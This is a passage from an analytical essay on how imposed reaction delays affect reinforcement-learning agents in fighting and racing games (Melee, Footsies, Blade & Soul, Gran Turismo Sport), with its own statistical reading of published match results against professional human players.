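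3. It combines that prediction with the action from decision 98 to predict the state at decision 102, then uses the action from decision 99 to predict the state at decision 103.
4. The policy, the part of the agent that chooses actions, picks one for the predicted state at decision 103. The game will execute the action at exactly that point.

If *s*(*t*, *i*) is the state predicted *i* decisions ahead of time *t*, *a*(*t*) is the action chosen at time *t*, and *P* is the model, the calculation is:

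*s*(*t*, 0) = the state seen at time *t*

*s*(*t*, *i* + 1) = *P*(*s*(*t*, *i*), *a*(*t* − *d* + *i*))

This calculation predicts the near future when actions are delayed. If observations were delayed instead, it would start from an old state and predict the present one. In both cases, the policy can behave as if there were no delay, as long as the prediction is right.

This makes learning easier. The walking character's nine possible queues lead to only five positions, from 3 to 7. A step right followed by a step left has the same result as staying put twice, so the agent should treat those two queues alike. The model converts each queue into the resulting position, and the policy only has to learn what to do there.

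Prediction gives the agent no new information. The model uses the same state and queue as an ordinary delayed agent, and neither can see an attack that the opponent has yet to begin. But prediction lets the agent learn how the game works separately from how to win. It gets far more feedback on the first task, because each prediction can soon be checked against the true state, while wins and losses are much rarer.

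The model itself contains three smaller networks. One adjusts the previous state, which suits quantities that change gradually, such as position. Another builds a new state from scratch. The last decides, for each part of the state, how much weight to give the adjusted version and how much to give the new one:

*P* = *F* × (*s* + *D*) + (1 − *F*) × *N*

Here *s* is the previous state, *D* the adjustment, *N* the new state and *F* the weight, between 0 and 1. The networks also share a memory of earlier states.

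### Training the model and crediting the right action

During training, Firoiu and colleagues compared each prediction with the state that followed. They penalised the squared error for positions and velocities. For categories, such as the animation state, the model gives each possibility a probability, and the penalty grows as the probability it gave the actual outcome falls.

They also changed which rewards count toward each action. Suppose an agent with a delay of seven decisions chooses an attack at decision 100. The attack can't affect the game before decision 107. If the agent scores a knockout at decision 103, one of its earlier actions must have caused it, and crediting the new attack would teach the agent the wrong lesson. The researchers therefore ignored all rewards from before the action took effect. The total for an action chosen at time *t* is:

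*R* = *r*(*t* + *d*) + *γr*(*t* + *d* + 1) + *γ*²*r*(*t* + *d* + 2) + …

Here *r* is the reward at each decision, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The change removes misleading rewards from the calculation, which partly fixes the problem the 2017 team suspected.

Many reinforcement learning agents train with a critic, a second network that estimates future reward. The critic isn't used in real matches, so Firoiu and colleagues could give it the true state at the moment each action took effect, which the training records already contained. The policy had to rely on the model's prediction, but a better-informed critic could evaluate its choices.

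### Predicting half the delay

The researchers then compared three Melee agents, all with a delay of four decisions and a frame skip of three. One made no predictions, one predicted two decisions ahead and one predicted all four.

Against the game's built-in opponent, the predicting agents did slightly worse. The model took time to run and train, so these agents got less practice in the same number of hours. The built-in opponent is also very predictable and has weaknesses that an agent can exploit without playing well. In the 2017 experiments, some agents learned to lure it into falling off the stage.

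When the three agents trained against each other, the one that predicted the whole delay did far better than the other two. Predicting half the delay was not enough, even though it reduces the number of possible queues the policy has to interpret from 54^4, or about 8.5 million, to 54^2, or 2,916. This may be because the policy still has to work out where its character will be, starting from an estimated state.

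Scripted opponents that don't punish slow responses can therefore give a misleading picture of how to handle a delay. Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) found something similar in their study of frame skip, *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*. Their agents learned a Street Fighter game against scripted bots and mostly performed best when they held each action for a long time, although this made them less responsive.

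### The matches with Professor Pro

For the final test, Firoiu and colleagues had their agents play Professor Pro, the top Melee player in the UK, who was ranked 41st internationally. All the agents had trained with a delay and made a decision every other frame.

| Delay | Average lag including frame skip | Prediction | Training | Agent's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decisions (200 ms) | 208 ms | None | 7 days | 0–6 |
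| 6 decisions (200 ms) | 208 ms | Whole delay | 3 days | 3–5 |
| 7 decisions (233 ms) | 242 ms | Whole delay | 10 days | 2–5 |

Every agent lost more games than it won against this opponent, despite still having some inhuman abilities. The agents read the game's memory directly, made 30 decisions a second and never reacted more slowly than usual. The advantage that the undelayed agent had shown in 2017 did not survive, though prediction seems to have recovered part of it.

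The samples are tiny, however. With a delay of six decisions, the agents won three of their 14 games, and all three wins went to the agent with prediction. If prediction made no difference and the wins were spread at random over the 14 games, that agent would still get all three about 15 percent of the time. When the agents played each other, the one with prediction had a clear advantage, which is better evidence that prediction helps.

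The results also don't prove that the predicting agents were weaker than Professor Pro. Together, the agents won five of 15 games against him. If the two sides were evenly matched, the agents would win five or fewer about 15 percent of the time. That figure assumes the games were independent, which they may not have been, because a professional can learn an agent's habits as he plays, while the agent stops learning once its training ends.

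At a delay of six decisions, the agent without prediction had also trained for more than twice as long as the agent with it, so extra training can't explain why the predicting agent did better. The agent with a delay of seven decisions was the same predicting agent after another week of training. Its results therefore can't isolate the effect of the extra 33 ms, because the longer training may have partly made up for the added delay.

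The biggest gap is the lack of a control in which an undelayed version of the 2018 agent also played Professor Pro. The 2017 agent scored 64 percent of the knockouts in its listed results. If it had that chance of scoring each knockout, it would win about 79 percent of games to four knockouts, compared with 33 percent for the predicting agents. But it was trained with a different method and faced different people, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the delay.

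Without that control, it is also impossible to tell whether the delay shifted the agents' advantage from reaction speed to anticipation. They had to learn to anticipate, which an undelayed agent hardly needs to do, and they may have become better at it than Professor Pro, but wins and losses alone can't show that.

### What the model left out

Firoiu and colleagues acknowledge that the model treated the opponent as part of the environment instead of representing them separately, as if a human player were as predictable as a falling object. The agent's own character is comparatively easy to predict because its next actions are already queued, but the agent has no access to the opponent's decisions.

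Suppose the opponent is equally likely to dodge one step left or one step right. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict a position in the middle. An agent that attacks there will always miss, while picking a side at random would let it hit half the time.

The model can do better with categories, since it can give jumping and blocking a 50 percent probability each. But it predicts each part of the state independently, so it can't represent that the opponent will be either in the air and jumping or on the ground and blocking. The policy may therefore receive a mixture of two situations that could never occur together.

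The researchers suggested training a model that takes both players' actions into account. The agent could then consider several possible opponent actions and choose a response that works well against all of them, using methods developed for poker. They also proposed running the model past the end of the delay to plan ahead. However, errors would build up with each step, and a search for good plans would tend to find ones that succeed only because the model is wrong.

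Some attacks would still land before the agent could respond, so it would have to guess before they began, as human players of fighting games do. A racing agent has an easier task, because a car's path over the next quarter of a second depends mostly on physics.

### Learning from human players

In *Slippi-AI*, Firoiu (writing as vladfi1) describes a successor to the 2017 agent that first imitates recorded human matches and then improves by playing against itself. He reports that this makes it play much more like a human.

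Imitating human play may be particularly useful under a delay. The people in the recordings couldn't react within 33 ms either, so their play already includes the habits that slow reactions require, such as covering several of the opponent's options at once. An agent that copies them doesn't have to discover these habits itself.

Imitation alone doesn't stop an agent from exploiting fast reactions, though. The *Project Nabla writeup* (2022) describes Melee agents that also copied tournament players before reinforcement learning, but with a delay of only two frames. After a small amount of reinforcement learning, they often still acted as if they had human reaction times, even though they could respond much faster. With more training, they began to "increasingly abuse their reaction time" and became less humanlike. The developer didn't measure any of this directly, but we would expect it if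 fast reactions earn more reward and imitation only delays their discovery.

The Slippi-AI agents tested in *Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) delay each action by 18, 21 or 24 frames, or 300 to 400 ms. This is well above the average human reaction time to a single expected signal and closer to the 332 ms that competitive Counter-Strike players needed to choose between two responses.

### Delayed agents against undelayed ones

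Janati and colleagues trained Melee agents called Faynt on about 840,000 human matches, then with reinforcement learning. They wanted the strongest possible player, so they added no delay. They then tested Faynt against 14 versions of Slippi-AI, which kept their delays of 21 or 24 frames.

The two Faynt agents, 10M and 75M, are named after their approximate parameter counts. The smaller one was trained with reinforcement learning for longer. When both sides used the same character, chosen from those the Slippi-AI version normally plays, Faynt 10M won 240 of 244 games and Faynt 75M won 149.

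It is tempting to conclude that the delay decided these games, but other results in the same work make that doubtful.

| Faynt agent (no added delay) | Opponent | Opponent's delay | Faynt's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10M, after its first round of reinforcement learning | Slippi-AI Grandmaster | 350 ms | 0 of 34 |
| 10M, final version | Slippi-AI Grandmaster | 350 ms | 24 of 24 |
| 75M, final version | Slippi-AI Grandmaster | 350 ms | 9 of 24 |
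| 10M, final version | Undelayed Slippi-AI | None | 68 of 68 |
| 75M, final version | Undelayed Slippi-AI | None | 58 of 68 |
| 75M, final version | Undelayed agents from the 2017 project | None | 234 of 238 |

In the first row, Faynt, which had no added delay, lost all 34 games to an agent with a 350 ms delay. Both played Fox, the only character Faynt had practised during reinforcement learning. After a second round of training with different settings, Faynt beat the same opponent in all 24 games, in which the two sides played twelve different characters. The opponent's delay was the same throughout, so the reversal must have come from Faynt's training.

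Faynt 75M also did better against the undelayed version of Slippi-AI than against the delayed Grandmaster version. Removing the delay doesn't guarantee a stronger agent. The undelayed version may have had less training or weaker settings, and the two sets of matches used different characters and stages.

The last row allows an indirect comparison with 2017. Slippi-AI Grandmaster, with a 350 ms delay, won most of its games against Faynt 75M, which won nearly every game against undelayed agents from the 2017 project that had outscored the professionals. This suggests that a well-trained agent with a long delay could now beat the early undelayed ones. But in fighting games, an agent that beats an opponent doesn't always beat everyone that opponent beats, and the 2017 agents in these matches were not the Captain Falcon agent that had played at the tournaments.

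The delay may still weaken the agents, but Janati and colleagues say that they have not isolated its effect. Their closest comparison is between two Slippi-AI agents that both play Fox, imitate the style of a player called Cody and differ in their delay by three frames, or 50 ms. When Faynt used other characters against them, Faynt 75M won seven of 50 games against the faster agent and 17 of 50 against the slower one. Faynt 10M won 35 and 43, respectively. The slower agent did worse against both, as expected if reaction time matters, but the two agents may also differ in how they were trained.

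### Missing matches against people

There appears to be no documented match result between a Slippi-AI agent and a top professional. vladfi1's project page mentions a video of a player called Aklo facing the agent but doesn't give the score or the agent's reaction delay. Several versions are named after the well-known players whose styles they imitate, such as Cody and Hax, so the names don't indicate wins over those players.

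HAL, a Melee agent by Eric Gu, also seems to have no recorded result against a top player. It trained with a delay of two frames, far below human reaction time. In matches that Janati and colleagues ran, HAL had no added delay but planned several actions at once and carried out two before planning again. It lost 3–2 and 3–1 to Faynt agents that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

Many people play Melee on Slippi Online, but its rules prohibit bots, and Janati and colleagues ask people not to use Faynt there. Tests against humans are therefore limited to private games and exhibitions, which don't always produce a complete record of wins and losses.

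In 2018, Firoiu and colleagues predicted that truly superhuman agents with human-level reactions would be possible. Slippi-AI looks like the best candidate so far to confirm this, because its agents are far stronger than early ones and play with a longer delay than was used in the Professor Pro matches. Without results against humans, the prediction remains untested in Melee.

Comparisons between programs can at least show how a delay changes what an agent learns. *FootsiesGym* compares agents trained in its simplified fighting game with no delay and with a delay of 12 frames, or 200 ms. The undelayed agent did better against an opponent that pressed buttons at random. Against an opponent that did nothing, the delayed agent won nearly all its games, while the undelayed one was brittle. An agent that learns mainly to punish its opponent's actions may learn little about how to start a fight,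 whereas a delay forces it to act without waiting for a cue.

That would be a shifted advantage if it also appeared against people. An opponent that stands still is a very weak test, and a person who wanted to beat the undelayed agent would have to keep avoiding the attacks it is good at answering. Janati and colleagues suggest training a single agent whose delay researchers can set before each match. It could play the same person at 0, 100, 200 and 300 ms, without the differences in training that make the existing Melee results hard to compare.

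## Fighting games with attacks too fast to answer

In a fighting game, an agent can wait to see an attack before responding if the attack takes long enough to land. A reaction delay forces the agent to predict any attack that would land before it could respond. Slightly faster reactions don't help against such an attack unless they give the agent enough time to respond after seeing it.

### The threshold between reacting and guessing

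An attack usually has three phases. During startup, which is the defender's warning time, the character has begun the move but can't hit anyone yet. The attack can then connect for a few active frames, and afterward the character needs some recovery frames before doing anything else.

A defender can answer an attack on sight only if:

startup > lag + time the defence needs

The lag here is the full time from the first frame of the attack until the defender's response reaches the game, not just the imposed delay. The defence may then need a few more frames, for example to raise a block.

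Suppose a game has a low attack with a startup of 8 frames and a high attack with a startup of 18. The defender has to block each at the right height, and a block takes 2 frames to go up.

| Defender's lag | Low attack (8 frames) | High attack (18 frames) | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 frames (67 ms) | Can react | Can react | Wait, then block at the right height |
| 12 frames (200 ms) | Too late | Can react | Block low by default and switch on seeing a high attack |
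| 16 frames (267 ms) | Too late | Too late | Guess |

With a lag of 12 frames, the defender is too slow to react to the low attack but is already blocking low. They can still switch to a high block in time, so they stop every attack, as an agent with no delay would. With a lag of 16 frames, they can no longer switch in time and have to guess.

Equal increases in delay can therefore have very different effects. In this exchange, the defender can still block everything with a delay of 12 frames, but not with 16. A 200 ms delay might leave an agent's advantage intact in one game and remove it in another where attacks are a few frames faster.

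Anticipation doesn't change which attacks are too fast to react to, because even agents with a predictive model, like the Melee agents Firoiu and colleagues trained, can't detect an attack before it starts.

### What a guess costs

Suppose that in the same game the defender loses 2 points of health to an unblocked high attack, 1 point to an unblocked low attack and none if the block is correct. A defender who can react loses 0 points whatever the attacker does.

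A defender who has to guess also has to be unpredictable. If they always block high, the attacker can attack low every time and take 1 point per attack. If they always block low, the attacker can take 2. When the defender blocks high with probability *q*, their average losses are:

against a high attack: 2 × (1 − *q*)

against a low attack: 1 × *q*

An attacker who knows *q* will choose whichever attack does more damage on average, so the defender does best by making the two averages equal. That happens at *q* = 2/3, where the defender loses an average of 2/3 of a point against either attack.

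If the attacker strikes high with probability *p*, they score an average of 1 − *p* points against a defender who blocks high and 2*p* against one who blocks low. Both averages equal 2/3, as before, when *p* = 1/3. The attacker should use the stronger high attack only a third of the time, because the defender usually blocks high.

A defender who can't react therefore loses 2/3 of a point more per attack than one who can, when both sides play optimally. But few attackers will get the mixture exactly right, and a defender who notices a habit in the attacker's choices can lose less.

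| Share of attacks that are high | Loss with the optimal mixture of blocks | Loss with the best response to the habit | Loss if the defender can react |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 0 (always block low) | 0 |
| One third | 2/3 | 2/3 (no habit to exploit) | 0 |
| Half | 2/3 | 1/2 (always block high) | 0 |
| Three quarters | 2/3 | 1/4 (always block high) | 0 |

Always blocking high against an attacker who mixes evenly reduces the average loss from 2/3 to 1/2 of a point, so reading the opponent saves 1/6 of a point per attack. A defender who can react gains nothing from reading the opponent because they already lose nothing.

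In fighting games, a delay could shift an agent's advantage away from reaction speed. An agent that can no longer block attacks on sight has a reason to learn how opponents behave, and it might become better at this than people are. It could also be harder to predict than a person, because a program can draw a random number for every choice while a person has to improvise.

But small habits are hard to detect. If an attacker goes high a third of the time, there is still about a 9 percent chance that at least ten of 20 attacks will be high, which would make the attacker appear to mix evenly. Acting on an opponent's habit is also risky. If the attacker notices that the defender always blocks high and switches to low attacks, the defender's average loss rises to 1 point, which is worse than if the defender had never tried to read the attacker.

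### Blocking and punishing in Footsies

*FootsiesGym*, which researchers at Como Research and Riot Games released in July 2026, gives the timings for Footsies, a simple open-source fighting game about moving in and out of range and looking for an opening. Players have no health bar and lose the round when a special attack hits them. After three blocks, any further attack breaks their guard and leaves them open.

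By default, the software delays each action by 8 frames, or 133 ms, and lets the agent decide every 4 frames. To work out which attacks an agent can block on sight, the researchers add to this delay a wait of zero to four frames for the next decision, depending on when the attack starts. They assume that a block takes effect immediately and that it succeeds if it ties with the attack.

Applying their method to the four attacks gives the following results.

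| Attack | Startup | No delay | 4 frames (67 ms) | 8 frames (133 ms) | 12 frames (200 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral attack | 4 frames | Always | Sometimes | Never | Never |
| Directional attack | 3 frames | Sometimes | Never | Never | Never |
| Neutral special | 11 frames | Always | Always | Sometimes | Never |
| Directional special | 2 frames | Sometimes | Never | Never | Never |

At the default delay, an agent can block only the neutral special on sight, and not every time. At 12 frames, which is close to human reaction time, it can't block any of the four attacks on sight. Even an undelayed agent sometimes fails to block the two fastest attacks, because it makes a decision only every four frames and that decision can come too late.

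The delay has less effect on punishing, which means hitting an opponent who has just attacked and missed. The defender has to land a hit before the attacker recovers, which takes 15 or 16 frames for the two regular attacks, 29 for the neutral special and 47 for the directional special. At a 12-frame delay, an agent may need 16 frames to respond and 3 or 4 more for its own attack to land. That is usually too slow to punish a regular attack but fast enough to punish either special.

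A delay of about human length would therefore stop an agent from blocking on sight but not from punishing the most dangerous mistakes. If the delay were constant, the agent could punish them very reliably, whereas a person might hesitate. This reliability would remain an advantage, although nobody has measured it in Footsies.

### How Footsies agents changed with the delay

As the delay grows, the Footsies agents go from purely reacting to predicting, and eventually to nearly random play. The researchers measured part of this by training agents with delays of 0 and 12 frames, with five runs for each delay and all other settings identical. The undelayed agents therefore serve as a control, which is rare in experiments with game-playing agents. As described in the section on Melee, the undelayed agents did better against an opponent pressing random buttons, and the delayed ones did far better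 against an opponent that stood still.

The threshold helps explain the second result. With a 12-frame delay, the agent can't block any attack on sight, so waiting for the opponent to attack is a poor plan. An undelayed agent can wait safely, but if its opponent never attacks, every game it doesn't win is a draw on time.

The same study's main agents, trained at the default delay of 8 frames (133 ms), fall in between. They won roughly 85 to 95 percent of games against the random opponent, but as training went on, they became more reactive and less willing to approach an opponent that stood still. The delay was evidently not enough to stop them from waiting. They could still sometimes block one special attack and had time to punish most misses.

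An important limitation of the experiment is that a Footsies agent receives only its own most recent action, and its network has no memory. The delayed Melee agents received the whole queue of actions that the game had yet to execute. At a 12-frame delay, three actions are waiting and the Footsies agent knows only one of them. It may therefore misjudge its own position as well as the opponent's intentions, and this handicap grows with the delay.

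This could explain some of the near-random play at high delays. The agents may be guessing because no attack is slow enough to answer, or because they have lost track of their own character. Someone watching a few exchanges might also mistake good guessing for random button pressing, since the best defender in the example with high and low attacks blocks high two thirds of the time in no particular order. The researchers give no figures for play at high delays that could distinguish these explanations.

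The researchers tested how predictable their agents were at the default delay by freezing each finished agent and training a new opponent specifically to beat it. The frozen agents won few of these games. The agents exploited most consistently came from a training method whose agents had beaten those from two other methods in direct matches. An agent can thus have a good win rate and still have habits that an opponent can learn to exploit.

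Repeating that test at several delays would show whether the agents make up for some of their lost speed by being unpredictable. If they do, they should remain just as hard to exploit at longer delays, whereas agents that lose their reactions without learning to guess well should become easier to exploit.

The agents also rarely faced the game's fastest attack, the directional special. To use this move, a player holds the attack button for 60 frames, then releases it while pressing a direction. At one decision every four frames, random play has about a 0.001 percent chance of producing that sequence, and the trained agents almost never used the move. Players can't see how long an opponent has been charging it, so against people who use it, the agents would have to guess, which training had hardly prepared them to do.

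None of these tests included human opponents. The researchers suggest that people could play the agents in a web browser, which would show whether the more active style of the 12-frame agents works against someone who fights back.

### What reading an opponent is worth

Predicting opponents has helped fighting-game programs that receive information late. Tang and colleagues built a program for FightingICE, where agents see the game 15 frames late. It uses the game's simulator to allow for the delay and to test possible sequences of its own actions, which requires a forecast of what the opponent will do in the meantime.

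The researchers compared several ways of forecasting the opponent's actions. The simplest assumed the opponent would stand still, and another picked actions at random. A third learned to imitate the opponent's actions from the previous round. A fourth learned from the same record but gave more weight to actions that had worked well for the opponent. The programs started each match with no information about the opponent and had about five seconds between rounds to learn.

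The table shows how often each version beat the one that expected its opponent to stand still. In every match, both sides used the same character, one of three in the game.

| Forecast of the opponent | Garnet | Lud | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 58% | 60% | 56% |
| Actions the opponent usually chose | 51% | 82% | 68% |
| Actions that worked for the opponent | 52% | 82% | 79% |

Learning from the opponent gave a large advantage with two characters but almost none with Garnet, for whom random guesses did slightly better. Another learning method won only 34 percent of its rounds with Garnet. Learning about an opponent is therefore not enough by itself to gain an advantage, even when reactions are slow.

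The forecast of the opponent's usual actions was more accurate, but the forecast of successful actions generally won more. Tang and colleagues suggest that an accurate imitation mostly predicts common moves and misses rare, powerful ones. Similarly, in the example of high and low attacks, the optimal attacker mostly attacks low, but the defender should block high more often because it loses twice as much when it fails to block a high attack.

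These results show that a program can learn something useful about an opponent within a match while playing under a 250 ms delay. It's unclear whether the delay made prediction more valuable, because Tang and colleagues didn't test the same programs without it, and a planner that looks several actions ahead needs to predict its opponent's actions even without a delay.

Fast reactions matter little against a sufficiently predictable opponent. Nguyen and colleagues trained one of their Street Fighter II agents to choose an action only once a second. On average, its next decision came half a second after an attack began, so it could rarely respond to anything in time. It still won all 100 test games against the scripted opponent it had trained against, while an agent that decided every four frames won only 74.

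The agents tended to repeat a few moves that happened to work. The once-a-second agent had learned to beat one script and did poorly elsewhere. It lost all 20 games against seven of eleven characters it had not trained against. A person would probably change tactics after losing to the same moves a few times.

### Blade & Soul agents against professionals

NCSOFT, a South Korean games company, tested delayed agents against people who could change their habits. *Creating Pro-Level AI for Real-Time Fighting Game with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) describes the agents, which the company trained for one-on-one duels in Blade & Soul. A duel ends when one player runs out of health. If neither has after three minutes, the player who dealt more damage wins.

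Players choose from 44 skills, including attacks, escapes, moves that disable the opponent and moves that resist being disabled. A player who resists just as the opponent tries to disable them gains the upper hand. Since both sides choose at the same time, players have to guess in some of these exchanges, however fast they react. NCSOFT used a training method that gives each action a probability instead of always picking the same one, partly because a fixed choice does badly in games like rock-paper-scissors.

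The company trained three agents with different fighting styles. All of them earned rewards for winning and for coming out ahead on health. The aggressive agent also lost a little reward for every moment the match continued and for keeping its distance. The balanced agent had smaller penalties for both. The defensive agent had neither penalty, and its rewards put more weight on its own health than on the opponent's. The agents trained against one another and against older versions of themselves, so each met all three styles.

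The rewards strongly affected match length. Matches averaged 67 seconds for the aggressive agent, 92 for the balanced one and 180 for the defensive one, which nearly always fought until time ran out.

The delay averaged 230 ms and was an action delay, applied between an agent's decision and its effect in the game. The agents chose skills every 100 ms. If the 230 ms doesn't include the wait for the next decision, their average lag was closer to 270 or 280 ms. They were even slower to change direction, because NCSOFT had them keep each choice of movement for about a second, which made purposeful movement easier to learn.

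Two former world champions tested the agents first. Three other professionals then played them at the game's 2018 world championship in Seoul. Each record in the table lists the agents' wins first. The intervals show the true win rates consistent with each record if the games were independent.

| Style | First tester | Second tester | Live event | Total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 5–1 | 4–0 | 2–0 | 11–1 | 65–99% |
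| Balanced | 2–1 | 2–4 | 1–2 | 5–7 | 19–68% |
| Defensive | 1–2 | 4–1 | 0–2 | 5–5 | 24–76% |
| All | 8–4 | 10–5 | 3–4 | 21–13 | 45–76% |

The agents won 62 percent of the 34 games. They were clearly competitive with professionals at this delay, but the interval around that rate includes 50 percent, so the record doesn't establish that they were better. At the live event, they won three games and lost four. GDC Vault's *Reinforcement Learning in Action*, a listing for NCSOFT's conference talk, gives the same result.

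### Whether the aggressive agent won by taking the initiative

The aggressive agent won 11 of its 12 games, while the other two together won 10 of 22. If style made no difference and the 13 losses fell at random among the 34 games, a gap at least this large would occur about 1 percent of the time.

The threshold may explain this. An agent with a quarter-second lag can't answer fast attacks on sight, but it can still make them. When it attacks, the opponent has to react or guess, and the agent's own delay matters less because it isn't waiting for a cue. In the example with high and low attacks, the side that attacks more often gains more from the other's wrong guesses. An aggressive style would then suit a delayed agent, much as the 12-frame delay in Footsies favoured agents that approached their opponents.

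The evidence for this is weaker than the 1 percent figure makes it look. Only five people played, and one person's games against the same agent aren't independent. The two testers could also play each agent as many times as they liked, so their records depend on whether they stopped after a few losses or kept playing until they had worked out the opponent.

The advantage also varied from person to person. The second tester lost 4–0 to the aggressive agent and 4–1 to the defensive one. Much of the difference between the two styles comes from the first tester and the live event.

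Each professional at the live event faced only one style, so any difference in results between styles could equally be due to the players. The aggressive agent beat Choi Sung-jin of South Korea 2–0. Baek (2018) reports in *NCSOFT dives deep into AI technology* that a defensive agent lost 2–1 to Nicholas Parkinson of the UK and 2–0 to Haoran Shen of China, but the scores in Oh and colleagues suggest that Parkinson played the balanced agent.

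Even if taking the initiative helped, it wouldn't necessarily be a shifted advantage. NCSOFT made the agent aggressive by changing its rewards, so the style didn't develop in response to the delay. Oh and colleagues list the delay among the conditions for the matches against professionals but don't say whether the agents also trained with it. If NCSOFT added it only for those matches, the agents could show only remaining advantages.

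NCSOFT reported no matches between professionals and undelayed versions of the agents. Such matches would be most informative if they included all three styles. If removing the delay improved the defensive agent's record much more than the aggressive agent's, that would suggest the delay mainly hurts agents that wait. If all three improved equally, the aggressive agent's success would need another explanation.

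Oh and colleagues offer one explanation, based partly on an interview after the two champions had tested the agents. People often need breaks between bursts of fighting, and the aggressive agent kept attacking without a pause. A reaction-time delay doesn't reduce this advantage, because delayed attacks are just as tiring to defend against.

Matches between programs fit this explanation, since the aggressive style gave no advantage against an opponent that never needed a break. Each of the three agents played 1,000 games against another NCSOFT agent trained without rewards for style. The aggressive agent won 59.5 percent, slightly less than the balanced agent's 63.8 percent and the defensive agent's 63.2 percent.

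## Gran Turismo lap times under added delay

In Quake III, Melee and Blade & Soul, a delayed agent faces opponents who can surprise it. In a racing game's time trial, one car laps the track against the clock with no opponents. In a race, drivers also have to pass, block and avoid each other.

Sony AI built an agent called GT Sophy for Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic racing simulator for the PlayStation 4. The agent set faster laps than the best human players, and its developers report that versions trained with delays of up to 250 ms did too. No delayed version raced against people, so the test only supports a claim about lap times.

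### How GT Sophy drives

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how GT Sophy learned to drive by trial and error. It earned reward for progress along the track and lost reward for leaving the track, hitting a wall or sliding. It reads its speed, acceleration and the load and slip of each tyre directly from the game. A map also gives it the shape of the road for roughly the next six seconds, which is more than 400 m at 250 km/h.

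GT Sophy chooses how far to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake ten times a second. Communicating with the game and computing each choice take 23 to 30 ms. Waiting for the next decision adds 42 ms on average, bringing the usual lag to about 65 to 72 ms. Competitive players use steering wheels and pedals that update the game 60 times a second. People don't make 60 separate decisions a second, but they can turn a wheel smoothly, while the agent steers in coarser steps.

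The delay test came out of peer review. In Nature's *Peer Review File*, one referee pointed out that an agent that makes only ten decisions a second can still react faster than a person, and asked how GT Sophy would drive with a 250 ms delay.

The researchers replied that smoother human control offset whatever GT Sophy gained by reacting faster. Their own results make this doubtful. They had tested rates from 5 to 60 decisions a second and found no substantial gain above ten. GT Sophy's limit of ten therefore can't have slowed it much, so it would have done little to offset the faster reactions.

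### Three delays on one track

The researchers also delayed what the agent perceived by 100, 200 or 250 ms and retrained it with each delay in place. All the delayed agents drove time trials in a GT3-class racing car at Lago Maggiore GP, a track with steep slopes and hairpin bends. Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) identifies the car that the undelayed agent drove there as a Porsche 911.

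The table assumes that each delay came on top of the agent's usual lag.

| Added delay | Average total lag | Distance covered at 250 km/h during the added delay | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65–72 ms | 0 m | Superhuman lap time |
| 100 ms | 165–172 ms | 7 m | Superhuman lap time |
| 200 ms | 265–272 ms | 14 m | Superhuman lap time |
| 250 ms | 315–322 ms | 17 m | Superhuman lap time |

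The ordinary time-trial agent, which had no added delay, is a proper control because the delayed agents used the same network design and learning algorithm. But Wurman and colleagues give no lap times for the delayed agents, so readers can't calculate how much time each delay added to a lap. They also don't name the human record they used as the standard.

### How much time the delay could have cost

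That record is probably one of two laps by Valerio Gallo, who won the game's Nations Cup in 2021. In a time trial in July 2021, he lapped Maggiore in 114.466 seconds and lost to GT Sophy's 114.249. He later improved to 114.181, which Sony AI dates to August. The researchers first submitted their paper on 9 August and reported the delay test in a revision, so they may well have known the faster time.

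The choice matters because the margins are small. Over 200 laps at Maggiore, the undelayed agent's best time was 114.071 seconds and its average was 114.208, with a standard deviation of 0.061. That average was slightly slower than Gallo's August record, but if the agent's lap times follow a bell curve, about a third of them beat it.

The claim that the delayed agents "achieved a superhuman lap time" may thus refer to their best laps. If a delay made every lap 0.1 seconds slower, only about 2 percent of laps would beat Gallo's August time, but an agent that drove 200 laps would still have a 98 percent chance of beating it at least once. The agent's best lap could be almost 0.4 seconds slower and still beat his July time. If the standard for "superhuman" was at least as strict as his July time, the delay slowed the agent's best lap by less than 0.4 seconds, or about 0.35 percent.

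Maggiore was a good track for the test. On the other two tracks where GT Sophy met champions in time trials, it won by 1.5 and 1.8 seconds, so a delayed agent could have lost more than a second a lap there without falling behind. At Maggiore, a much smaller loss could have put it behind. However, the time lost to a delay may differ between tracks, since Dragon Trail Seaside has walls close to the racing line and cars at the Circuit de la Sarthe exceed 300 km/h.

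A quarter-second delay also mattered less than the choice of learning algorithm. Sony AI had modified a standard algorithm to learn the range of rewards that might follow an action instead of only the average. Agents trained without this change did not beat the best human at Maggiore, even with no added delay.

The delay may have made learning harder without changing the final result. All 15 undelayed training runs at Maggiore produced superhuman laps, most within ten days and the slowest after 25. Wurman and colleagues don't report how many runs they made with each delay or how long the runs took.

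### Why an old view does little harm on an empty track

At 250 km/h, a car covers about 17 m in 250 ms. An agent that treated a view 250 ms old as current would brake about 17 m too late for every corner it approached at that speed.

But nearly all of those 17 m are predictable. If a car has speed *v* and acceleration *a*, the distance it covers in time *t* is:

*v* × *t* + ½ × *a* × *t*²

If the car can brake at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, then in 250 ms it would travel 16.7 m under full braking, compared with 17.4 m at constant speed. An agent with no record of whether it was braking could therefore still estimate its position along the track to within about 60 cm. At the same acceleration, a hard turn could move the car sideways by up to 60 cm, which matters more because it can put a wheel off the track.

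The agent can remove most of this remaining uncertainty because it chose the controls itself and the game's physics don't change. Unlike the Melee agents, which had a separate predictive model, the delayed Gran Turismo agents had the same design as the undelayed one, so they must have learned any anticipation as part of learning to drive.

The agents may not even have needed to remember their latest actions, because a good time-trial agent drives almost the same lap every time. If it always reaches its braking point 17 m after passing a certain spot, it can learn to brake when the delayed observation shows that spot. The delay becomes part of the timing that the agent has to learn anyway.

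Skilled people also drive this way, because they have practised the track and know where to brake before they get there. Neither they nor GT Sophy spend much of a time trial reacting to surprises, so GT Sophy probably never gained much from faster reactions and loses little when they are delayed. The researchers made a similar point to the referees, writing that driving is "not a twitch game".

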